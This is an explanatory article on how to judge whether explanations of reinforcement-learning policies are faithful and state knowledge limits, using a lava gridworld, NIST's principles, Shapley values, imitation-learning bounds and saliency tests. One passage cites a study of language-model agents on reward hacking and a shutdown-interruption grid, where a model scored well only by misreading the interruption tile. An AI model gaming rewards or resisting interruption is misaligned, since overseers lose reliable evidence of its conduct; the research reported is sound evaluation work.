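# How to tell whether an explanation of a reinforcement-learning policy is accurate, and whether it states the limits of what the policy knows

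## What it means for an explanation of a policy to be accurate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps whatever the agent observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and a reader can learn almost nothing from its internal numbers about why the agent chose a particular action. Researchers have built many methods to explain these choices. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the interest to a project on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency. A later survey with the same main title, by Saulières (2026), covers more than 250 papers.

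Any explanation of an agent's behaviour is a claim about what produced it, and that claim can be wrong. Explanation accuracy is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour. Many researchers call this faithfulness, and they often call a number meant to estimate it a fidelity score.

### A grid with lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of toy environments for testing agents. In one of them, lava world, an agent must cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose also that stepping into the lava loses it 50 points and ends the episode, which is one run of the game.

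The state is the position of the agent, lava, walls and goal at one moment. The actions are up, down, left and right. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, and the return is the total over the episode, so an agent that reaches the goal in ten steps gets a return of 50 − 10 = 40. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step it lies in the future. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with a factor of 0.99, but the sums below omit discounting.

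The agent is now in a cell with lava directly above it, a wall directly below it and the goal six steps to the right. Its policy is to move right in this cell and take the shortest safe path from everywhere else. The action-value, usually written *Q*, is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. The state's value, *V*, is the expected return from following the policy for every action, including this one, and here it is 44. The advantage of an action is *Q* − *V*.

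| Action | What follows | Action-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Goal after 6 steps | 50 − 6 = 44 | 0 |
| Down | Bumps into the wall, then 6 steps to the goal | 50 − 7 = 43 | −1 |
| Left | One step back, then 7 steps to the goal | 50 − 8 = 42 | −2 |
| Up | Lava | −50 − 1 = −51 | −95 |

No advantage is above zero because this policy always takes the best action. If it sometimes took a worse one, *V* would be lower and going right would have a positive advantage.

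An agent might go right in a cell with lava above it because its policy detects the lava and steers away, or because its policy has memorised a route that goes right in this cell whatever is above. The explanation "it goes right because of the lava" is true only of the first policy. But both policies make the same moves and earn the same returns on the training grid, so we can't tell which one the agent has by watching it there.

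In an experiment on robustness, Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on a single layout, and then moved the bridge over the lava up or down by one cell. Average returns fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and some bumped into the same wall for the entire episode. The networks' input always included the position of every lava cell. They may have learned a fragile reaction to lava that failed when the layout changed. Even so, explaining their good behaviour in training with "it avoids lava" would have been badly misleading.

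### The forms that explanations take

A saliency map is a heat map over the agent's input, marking the parts that supposedly influenced an action. On the lava grid, it might highlight the cell above the agent. A surrogate policy is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that researchers train to copy the policy and then show in its place. It might contain the rule "if lava is above, go right." A counterfactual state is a slightly altered situation in which the policy would act differently, such as the same grid with ordinary floor where the lava was.

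Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts before training and gives an action-value for each part. In the cell below the lava, going right is worth 50 for the goal and −6 for the steps, while going up is worth −50 for the lava and −1 for the step. A summary of important moments is a short selection of clips or states. One common rule, which Milani and colleagues describe, ranks states by the gap between the best and worst action-values. That gap is 95 in the cell below the lava and about 2 on open floor, so the summary would show the lava. Some methods explain in words, by filling in a template or generating free text.

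These forms make different sorts of claims, so "accurate" means something different for each. Anyone with access to the policy can check a single counterfactual state by feeding it in and seeing what the agent does. A saliency map's claim is less clear, since "influenced" may mean several things. A surrogate, as Milani and colleagues note, shows an approximation and not the original policy. A surrogate tree can match every choice the policy makes on the training grid and still give the lava as the reason for a route that the policy memorised.

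### NIST's four principles

The best-known official statement of what explanations owe their readers comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published there in September of that year, ask the following of any system that is supposed to be explainable:

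- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

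The principle called "explanation" sets no standard of quality at all. A system that prints a false or unintelligible reason satisfies it.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was right. For example, the memorising agent moves correctly on the training grid, but the explanation of its moves in terms of lava is wrong.

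An explanation can also be accurate about the policy while being false about the environment. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the same kind of lava grid and had them write out their thoughts before each move. In one episode, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote "I'm directly underneath the clear gap to the right of the lava" when it was still underneath the lava. It moved up and finished with a return of −55. The sentence misstates the agent's position, but it may still be an accurate explanation of the move if the miscount caused it. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether it did, and the episode alone is not enough to tell.

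They also report a model that behaved well for a bad reason. In a grid used to measure whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as well as possible because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. A designer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepts being shut down. The model's written reasoning, if faithful, was more useful here than the score.

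Phillips and colleagues at NIST accept that a short explanation for a lay reader leaves out detail that an engineer would need, and they want measures of accuracy to allow for that. This seems sensible, but it makes it harder to distinguish an explanation that leaves something out from one that misleads.

### Accurate or merely convincing

The lava story about the memorising agent would persuade almost anyone, but persuasiveness is separate from accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They complain that researchers often conflate the two or don't say which one they are measuring.

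One of their examples is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Milani and colleagues cite similar work in reinforcement learning, which collects people's reasons for actions in a game and uses them to rationalise what the agent does. They warn that these rationalisations can raise trust without being based on how the agent decides. On the lava grid, human players would naturally say that they went right to avoid the lava. A generator trained on their sentences would produce the same explanation for the memorising agent.

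Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot simply judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether people do better at a task when they have the explanation. Their counterexample is an imaginary heat map over a text that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps, and their results improve, even though every map misrepresents what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such a system is useful but object to calling it faithful. They give the example of a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real grounds. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further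 and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

The remaining problem is how to measure faithfulness without asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests depend on a few assumptions. One is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, which is how researchers justify scoring a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original. The two lava policies are a counterexample, at least when they are tested only on the training grid. Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar decisions involve similar reasoning, so a good explanation should change little when the input barely changes. Tests that erase part of the input to see whether the decision changes depend on a third assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse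 this one, and the lava example shows why it can fail, since a gap in the lava matters only in combination with where the agent is standing.

They also think that a yes-or-no verdict is too strict. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always disagree on some input, and finding one such input proves little. They would prefer degrees of faithfulness, perhaps varying by task or region of the input. Nobody has settled how to assign those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and the conclusions drawn from them can vary by task or model.

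### Limits of the policy and limits of the explanation

NIST's fourth principle differs from the other three in that it concerns when a system should operate at all, and what it should declare when it should not. Phillips and colleagues describe two ways a system can exceed its knowledge limits, using the example of a program that identifies bird species. In the first, a user submits a picture of an apple, which is outside the program's domain, and the program should report that it can find no bird. In the second, the picture shows a bird but is too blurry for the program to identify the species, so its confidence in the most likely one falls below an internal threshold. The program should then report that it detected a bird but that the image quality is too low.

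NIST's draft principles for explainable AI nearly excluded agents. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, published on 18 August 2020, defined output as "the result of a query to an AI system" (ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* reprints the opening). This definition suits a loan application but fits an agent badly, since nobody queries an agent before each step. In its public comment, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, objected that agents produce a series of actions in response to a command or goal. It asked NIST to count the whole stream of consequential actions as output. Thomas Boggs of the defence contractor Leidos made much the same complaint and named reinforcement-learning agents specifically. Haga and Vickers of the Institute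 for Defense Analyses also made this complaint, using self-driving cars as their example.

The final report defines output as the outcome from, or "the action taken by", a system performing a task, and says that for automated driving the output could be the navigation itself. This definition covers agents. It is less clear whether it covers a sequence of actions, because the definition mentions a single action while the driving example suggests a whole route.

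The Future of Life Institute also praised the inclusion of knowledge limits, which it described as "often neglected" in discussions of explainable AI and perhaps the most important of the four principles. It warned, though, that a single probability is not enough to meet the principle because it blends several kinds of uncertainty, such as uncertainty about an input that falls between two familiar categories and uncertainty about an input unlike anything in training. The draft let a system operate either under its design conditions or when it was sufficiently confident, but the final text requires both. This change matters for policies because a network can assign high confidence to a move that takes the agent into the lava.

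Boggs also objected to the blurry bird example, because a blurry picture lacks information and no amount of knowledge would help. On this view, a true knowledge limit is a sharp picture of a species that the program never learned. The lava grid with the moved bridge is very close to that case. It is still a lava grid and everything in it is plainly visible, but the agent has no experience of it. Neither the apple nor the blurry bird example covers this case, which is probably the one that matters most for agents. Haga and Vickers asked NIST for literature to support the two-way division, but the final report keeps the division and cites nothing for it. Phillips and colleagues leave knowledge limits out of their review of evaluation methods because they knew of little work on the subject.

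The report is also inconsistent about knowledge limits, defining them by what the system does but presenting them in its diagram as a property of explanations. For policies, it helps to separate the policy's limit, beyond which its actions are unreliable, from the explanation's limit, beyond which it no longer describes the policy. Milani and colleagues point out that a surrogate trained on examples of the policy's play is based only on the states in those examples. Suppose a policy plays well with the bridge in either position, but a tree is trained to copy it only from games with the bridge in the upper one. When the bridge moves down, the policy still plays well, but the tree's training examples don't include that position, so a reader who relies on the tree will predict the wrong moves.

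An explanation can also remain accurate when the policy fails. "This agent repeats a memorised route and ignores the lava" correctly describes the memorising agent both before and after the bridge moves, including on the run where it enters the lava. The sentence also comes close to stating the policy's limit. A saliency map cannot state such a limit, because it colours an unfamiliar grid in the same way as a familiar one.

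### Why sequences are harder than single predictions

NIST's bird program and Jacovi and Goldberg's text models make one prediction at a time. A policy takes a series of actions, and rewards can come long after the actions that earned them. In the cell below the lava, going right earns −1, the same as going left or bumping into the wall. Going right is better because it leads to the 50 points at the end of the route. An explanation that mentions only the present input leaves out this later reward.

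There is also usually no labelled right answer. A program that identifies birds can be checked against the species name that comes with each photograph, but nobody marks the correct move in each state of a long game. The designer sees a return at the end, and a poor return may result from a choice many steps earlier. So although Phillips and colleagues say that established measures of decision accuracy exist, the decision accuracy of a single action is itself uncertain.

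The agent's actions also change what it sees next. Suppose a researcher covers one cell of the grid at the third step to test whether it matters, and the agent goes left instead of right. From the fourth step on, the agent faces different states, so any later difference in behaviour reflects both the covered cell and the agent's new position. A surrogate's small errors grow in the same way. It may agree with the policy in 99 cells out of 100 but disagree in the cell below the lava, where a wrong move can take the agent into the lava.

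A policy can also encounter unfamiliar conditions in more ways than a classifier can. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates several on its own grid: the agent starts from a different side, stationary obstacles begin to move, the rewards change, or the agent's view of its surroundings is shifted by one cell.

Few explanation methods address sequences of interactions. Saulières counts 13 works that explain a sequence, compared with 90 that explain a single action and 176 that explain a policy as a whole, and suspects that researchers carried over their habits from explaining classifiers.

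## What theory says about checking explanations of sequential decisions

Some results about explanations of policies hold before anyone runs an experiment. Each of them rests on assumptions, and real agents often break these.

### The action, the return and the value estimate

An explanation has to be about something specific, such as an agent's action-values or its choice between actions. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the higher action-value, and the values are 50 for going right and 49.8 for going left. If the goal moves 40 steps further away, the values fall to 10 and 9.8. The expected return is much lower, but the agent still goes right, by the same margin. If instead a loose tile on the right-hand path lowers the value of going right only from 50 to 49.7, and the value of going left stays at 49.8, the agent goes left. A saliency map computed from the action-values would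 highlight the goal and barely show the tile, but a reader who wants to know why the agent went right and not left needs to see the tile more than the goal.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek found this kind of confusion in earlier work and tried to remove it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) extends their analysis and separates three targets of explanation: the agent's behaviour (its choice of action), the outcome (the return it earns) and the prediction (an estimate of that return, often the agent's own).

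Their tool is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Let the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. With *n* players, and *v(C)* for the payoff that a group *C* achieves without the others, player *i* receives

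φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every group *C* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*. No other division meets all four of Shapley's conditions: the shares add up to the whole change in payoff, players who always add the same amount get the same share, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are combined in a weighted sum, so are the shares.

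To explain a policy, Beechey and colleagues treat the input features as the players. A group is the set of features the agent can see, and the payoff is whichever of the three targets is being explained.

Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a right turn at the second takes the car off the map.

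The calculation depends on what the car would do with part of the sign hidden. Beechey and colleagues average its behaviour over the states it visits that match the visible part. With nothing visible, the car is equally likely to be at either junction, so the probability of turning right is 0.5. Either the arrow or the distance alone identifies the junction, which raises the probability to 1. The arrow's share in the right turn is therefore ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. The table gives the same calculation for all three targets at the first junction.

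| Target | Nothing visible | Arrow only | Distance only | Both | Arrow's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return actually earned | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

So the same arrow in the same state gets a positive, a zero and a negative score, and all three are correct. One is positive because the arrow makes the car turn right, one is zero because the turn makes no difference to the return, and one is negative because an observer who reads the arrow learns that the car is at the junction further from its destination.

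Several earlier studies ran SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, on an agent's value estimates. The results can be badly misleading when read as explanations of behaviour. When a perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player faces a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw, so the estimated return is zero in every position and every square gets a share of zero, even the two with the opposing marks that force the player to block. The outcome version gives those two squares the largest shares. Beechey and colleagues also built a small grid in which going north is always best. The agent's vertical coordinate gets a share of −0.5 for the value estimate there, although hiding it changes neither the action nor the return.

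A feature's contribution to the agent's behaviour can also differ from its contribution to the outcome. In another of their grids, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to the return, because an agent that sees only the horizontal coordinate is also more likely to take the worst action.

Shapley values are easy to misread even when the target is fixed. In the 2023 paper, the team explained why one coordinate mattered more than the other to a simulated taxi, but they later found that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions. They corrected this in the 2025 paper. The original explanation was plausible because it covered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over. The team also warns that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

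For behaviour and prediction, averaging the shares over many states cannot explain the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's average share is exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the policy visits them. The shares cancel in the road-sign example, where the arrow adds 0.25 to the probability of a right turn at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second.

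Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a payoff for each of the 2ⁿ groups of features, and each payoff is an average over states. Beechey and colleagues did it for a 4-by-4 Minesweeper board, which has 16 features, 65,536 groups and about 175,000 states, and they describe this as the feasible limit. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train further neural networks to estimate the payoffs and shares. They prove that the estimates are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible fit, but only in states that the policy visits. It is hard to tell from the training error whether the fit is that good, because even the best possible network makes errors when it predicts actions from partial information. The explanation of the policy therefore depends on other networks that also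 need checking.

### Inputs that the environment never produces

Suppose the car's program reads only the arrow. The distance should then get no credit for the right turn, but the calculation above still gives it 0.25, because the arrow and the distance always change together. Averaging over matching states measures how much each feature helps predict the action, whether or not the program reads it.

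The usual alternative is to fill in a hidden feature with values from any visited state, whether or not they fit with the visible part. For this program, that correctly gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0. But the calculation requires running the program on a left arrow with 10 miles, a sign that doesn't exist on this map. That doesn't matter for a program that ignores distances, but a neural network that uses both features hasn't been trained on that combination, so its output could be almost anything.

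Beechey and colleagues note that SHAP fills in features in this second way, so the earlier studies assumed, usually without saying so, that the features of a state vary independently, which they rarely do. Filling in Tic-Tac-Toe squares from other positions can produce a board with four noughts and one cross, which no legal game reaches. Covering part of a screen with a grey patch has the same problem, since an agent that never saw grey patches in training has not learned to treat one as missing information. Researchers could instead train a new policy without the feature, but that policy solves a different problem and may learn different behaviour for reasons unrelated to the original policy.

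Impossible inputs can show what the network computes, but they may have nothing to do with what the agent does in its environment. Realistic inputs avoid this problem but give credit to features the network doesn't use. Beechey and colleagues prefer realistic inputs. They argue that a neural network tends to use every feature at least a little, so crediting an unused one is rare. That argument is reasonable for a large network, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know which of two correlated features the network relies on.

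Neither method works on the lava grid, because the agents trained on a single layout and every lava cell holds lava in every state they visit. Hiding the lava and filling it in from other visited states always puts it back. Both methods therefore give the lava a share of zero in the agent's behaviour, whether the agent memorised its route or really does steer away from lava. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher has to supply layouts that neither has seen.

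### Small disagreements over long runs

How accurate a surrogate policy is depends partly on how long the agent acts, even when the surrogate picks the same action as the original policy in 99% of states. Suppose the two policies have a 1% chance of disagreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, and both face the same chance events. The probability that their runs coincide is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, over 100 steps and about 0.00004 over 1,000 steps.

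The relevant theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from examples of the expert's actions. A surrogate is such a program, and its expert is the original policy. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. If the copy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the states the expert visits, its expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

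One factor of *T* arises because the copy has *T* chances to make its first mistake. The other arises because a mistake can take the copy into states the expert never visited, where it had no examples to learn from and may keep making mistakes until the end. The bound is tight, meaning that for some tasks the performance gap between the copy and the expert grows with the square of the length.

At 99% agreement, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 1 over 10 steps. Over 100 steps it allows 100, which is the most any policy could incur, so the bound guarantees nothing at 100 steps or more. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this maximum by writing the bound as the smaller of *T* and *T*²ε. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1 over 100 steps, a surrogate would have to agree with the original 99.99% of the time.

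This bound is far too pessimistic for many tasks, because some mistakes are easy to undo. In the cell below the lava, a surrogate that bumps into the wall loses one point and can carry on along the same route, while one that goes up loses 95. Ross and colleagues prove a milder bound for recoverable mistakes. If a single wrong action loses at most *u* points when the original policy takes over straight afterwards, the surrogate scores at most *uT*ε points less than the original policy. That gap grows only in proportion to the length of the task when *u* stays small. However, ε now has to be the rate of disagreement in the states that the surrogate reaches by itself. Researchers don't measure that rate when they score a surrogate on recordings of the original policy.

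They could measure it fairly easily. Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the copy, records what the expert would have done in each state the copy reached, adds those actions to the training examples and trains the copy again. A human expert would take a long time to label thousands of states, but a policy is a program and can do it in seconds. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case querying the expert gives no improvement over plain copying.

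The figure of 0.37 depends heavily on disagreements being independent across steps. An agreement score of 99% over runs of 100 steps could mean that the surrogate disagrees with the policy once in every run, and so never matches a whole run, or that it is wrong throughout one run in a hundred and matches the other 99 perfectly. Disagreements may also be harmless, as when two routes are equally short, and someone who wants a reason for only the next action doesn't need whole runs to match. A per-step score should therefore be reported with at least the length of the runs and a measure of how much the disagreements worsen the outcome.

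### What attributions cannot reveal

An attribution method gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Users naturally take a positive number to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that under the following conditions neither inference is safe:

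- The method is complete: its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs such as the training data or a single black image.
- The method is linear: when the output is simply a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the number it would get alone.
- The baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
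- The model may be any member of a rich class, which includes functions that behave as the user wonders near the input and then bend in straight pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

SHAP and another common method, Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear. A user might apply a rule to the numbers either method produces to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input. For any such rule, the worst-case rate of correct answers when one hypothesis is true and the worst-case rate when the other is true add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the model would also achieve a total of 1.

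An example with one feature shows why. A robot measures its distance from some lava, which is now 2 metres, and the baseline is 10 metres. Two value networks both give moving forward a value of 44 at each of these distances. Just below 2 metres, the first network's value drops steeply, while the second's is the same at every distance. Completeness forces the attribution to be 44 − 44 = 0 for both, so it can't show which robot is sensitive to the lava. Changing only the values at 10 metres could also give two networks that behave identically near the lava any attributions at all.

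This is a worst-case result, so training may still usually produce networks for which the attributions are a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attributions could predict how the output responded to small changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but no better than guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for a family of very simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time on average. The experiments all used ordinary prediction models, so they are only indirect evidence about policies.

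The theorem applies to a policy as much as to any other function, but it doesn't cover some cases that matter for reinforcement learning. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for the version of SHAP that fills in hidden features independently. They expect a similar result for the version Beechey and colleagues favour, which uses only realistic inputs, but leave the proof to future work. They also assume that inputs are continuous, or discrete with more than a few values, so the theorem covers a robot's joint angles but not an arrow that points either left or right.

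Most attribution methods do describe linear models correctly, and the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, correctly describes the effect of very small changes. The gradient is less helpful for policies. When an agent takes the action with the highest value, its choice stays constant over whole regions of inputs and then jumps, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses the gradients of such step-like functions as an example of an explanation that is uninformative but not trivial. Accuracy alone is also too weak a requirement because, as the same paper points out, a tautology is perfectly faithful but tells the user nothing.

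The most dependable alternative to an attribution is to query the model directly. This means changing a feature many times near an input and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this method never detects an effect that isn't there. It catches a real effect with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of queries increases, provided there is a known limit to how steeply the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing some features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. For ten features at once, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detection. For a single feature, their formula gives about the same chance with five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

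A different impossibility appears when features are strongly correlated, as on the road signs. Two training runs may then produce policies that perform equally well, one relying on the arrow and the other on the distance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method of ranking features can be faithful to each model, stay stable across such models and put all the features in order. If an explanation changes after a researcher retrains an agent, the explanation method may therefore not be at fault, because the new agent may work differently.

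### Explanations that are exact by construction

Some methods, such as reward decomposition, avoid approximation altogether. Reward decomposition builds the explanation into the agent by splitting the reward into named parts, which Milani and colleagues write as *R* = Σ *R*_c for a set of reward types *c*. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the action-value splits in the same way, as *Q* = Σ *Q*_c. The difference in value between two actions can then be broken down by reward type too. In the cell below the lava, going right beats going up by 95 points, of which 50 come from reaching the goal, 50 from avoiding the lava and −5 from the extra steps.

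If the agent adds up its estimates of the parts and chooses the action with the highest total, the decomposition is an exact account of the comparison that produced the action. But the estimates themselves may be wrong. Suppose the bridge moves and the cell to the right now contains lava, but the agent's estimates haven't changed. The decomposition for going right still shows 50 for the goal, 0 for lava and −6 for steps, a total of 44, while the true value is −51.

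The decomposition also does not show where an estimate came from, because the agent that memorised its route and the agent that detects lava can have identical numbers for every part. Many algorithms, including the A2C algorithm from the lava experiments, train one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. Splitting the value estimate gives an exact description of the second network, which did not choose the action.

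Formal abductive explanations give a stronger guarantee. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values fix the action, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing this guarantee. For the memorising agent, its position alone is such a set, since it goes right from that cell under any layout. For an agent that goes right only because of the lava above it, the set has to include that lava. Abductive explanations can distinguish these two agents, which Shapley values could not, because the guarantee covers layouts that neither agent met in training. It also covers combinations that the environment can never produce, so the set may include a feature just to rule out an impossible case. Proving the guarantee requires accounting for every combination of values of the remaining features, usually by translating the network into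 logic and running an automated solver. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

STACHE, a method that Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, introduced, gets exact answers by searching and needs no access to the network's weights. It applies to policies that always take the same action in the same state, in environments whose states consist of a few discrete factors. For a taxi in a grid world, these are the row, the column, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the number of unit steps between their numerical factors plus the number of other factors that differ, and two states are neighbours if the distance is 1. To explain an action, the algorithm works outwards from the present state:

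1. Put the present state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and look up the policy's action there.
3. If the action is the same as in the present state, add this state to the "robustness region" and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
5. When the queue is empty, keep the counterfactuals that are closest to the present state.

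The search returns the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the present one in which the action stays the same, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. It cannot miss the nearest counterfactual, because all closer states have the same action and the search continues through them. The method uses no surrogate or sampling, and anyone with access to the policy can repeat the check state by state.

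Elashkin and Grumberg ran STACHE on a taxi agent at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi stands next to its passenger. The untrained agent tried to drive north into a wall, and its region, the set of states where it kept the same action, contained nine apparently unrelated states. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked the passenger up, with a region of three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed their action, as it should. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent went north, and any change to the state changed its action. The fully trained agent went south, with a region of 125 states. A large region therefore doesn't by itself show that a decision is good, since a competent agent should keep some actions across many states and change others readily.

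The lava grid shows this more clearly. Suppose the factors are the agent's position and the row of the bridge. The memorising agent goes right wherever the bridge is, so its region covers every layout, including those where going right is fatal. The agent that detects lava has a smaller region. The region shows exactly how far the explanation "it goes right here" remains true, and very few explanations include that information. But it doesn't show where going right is a good idea, so it marks a limit of the explanation, not of the policy.

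The search can also include impossible inputs. The taxi world has 500 combinations of factors, but only 404 can occur. In the other 96, the passenger is waiting at their own destination while the taxi is somewhere else. Elashkin and Grumberg include these states deliberately to probe the policy's logic, but a counterfactual that uses one describes a situation that never arises in the task.

The main drawback is that the search scales poorly. The full version has to query the policy in every state of the region and along its edge, which is easy for 125 states but infeasible for most games. A shorter version stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals and returns only part of the region, but even this is impractical with images. A single screen of 84 by 84 grey pixels, a common input size for game-playing agents, has up to 14,112 neighbours that differ by one shade in one pixel,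 and nearly 100 million states at a distance of two. Researchers can shrink the search by describing the screen with a few factors, such as the positions of the objects on it. However, they have to choose those factors, and a different choice can change which counterfactual is nearest.

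## Tests that mask inputs, randomise networks or disrupt time steps

Exhaustive search can show whether an explanation is correct for an agent driving a taxi on a small grid, but not for one that plays a game from screen images. Researchers have to explain agents of the second kind with approximate methods and then test the explanations. The tests that take the fewest resources use a program instead of human judges. The program changes the agent's input, network or actions and measures the effect.

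Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran what they believe was the first such comparison of saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents. They trained one agent on each of four Atari video games: Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Every agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in the screen and outputs an action-value for each action. They compared five methods, all of which alter parts of the screen and record how the outputs change:

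- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small black or grey square across the screen and scores each position by how far the value of the chosen action falls.
- Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes in the values of all the actions.
- SARFA looks for changes specific to the chosen action and marks down patches that also disturb the other actions.
- RISE covers the screen with a thousand or more random masks and scores each pixel by the values the agent gives when that pixel is visible.
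- LIME cuts the screen into irregular patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the visible patches.

### Randomising the network layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues devised the randomisation check in 2018 for image classifiers. It goes as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map of one screen for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map of the same screen again.
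3. Randomise the next layer back as well, compute the map again, and carry on until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about the game, so if its map looks much like the trained agent's map, the trained agent's map cannot be showing what the agent learned. Huber and colleagues compared the two maps for 1,000 screens from each game, using the rank order of the pixels, local structure and the edges in the picture. They set up these measures so that two unrelated random maps scored below 0.04 on average.

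Most of the methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity did not do well. Randomising the output layer changed its maps much less than it changed those of Occlusion Sensitivity. This is a serious fault, since the output layer turns what the network has detected into a preference for one action. The two methods are otherwise very similar, so Huber and colleagues changed one component at a time to find the cause. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The original formula seems to pick up any general disturbance in the outputs, even one unrelated to the action the agent took.

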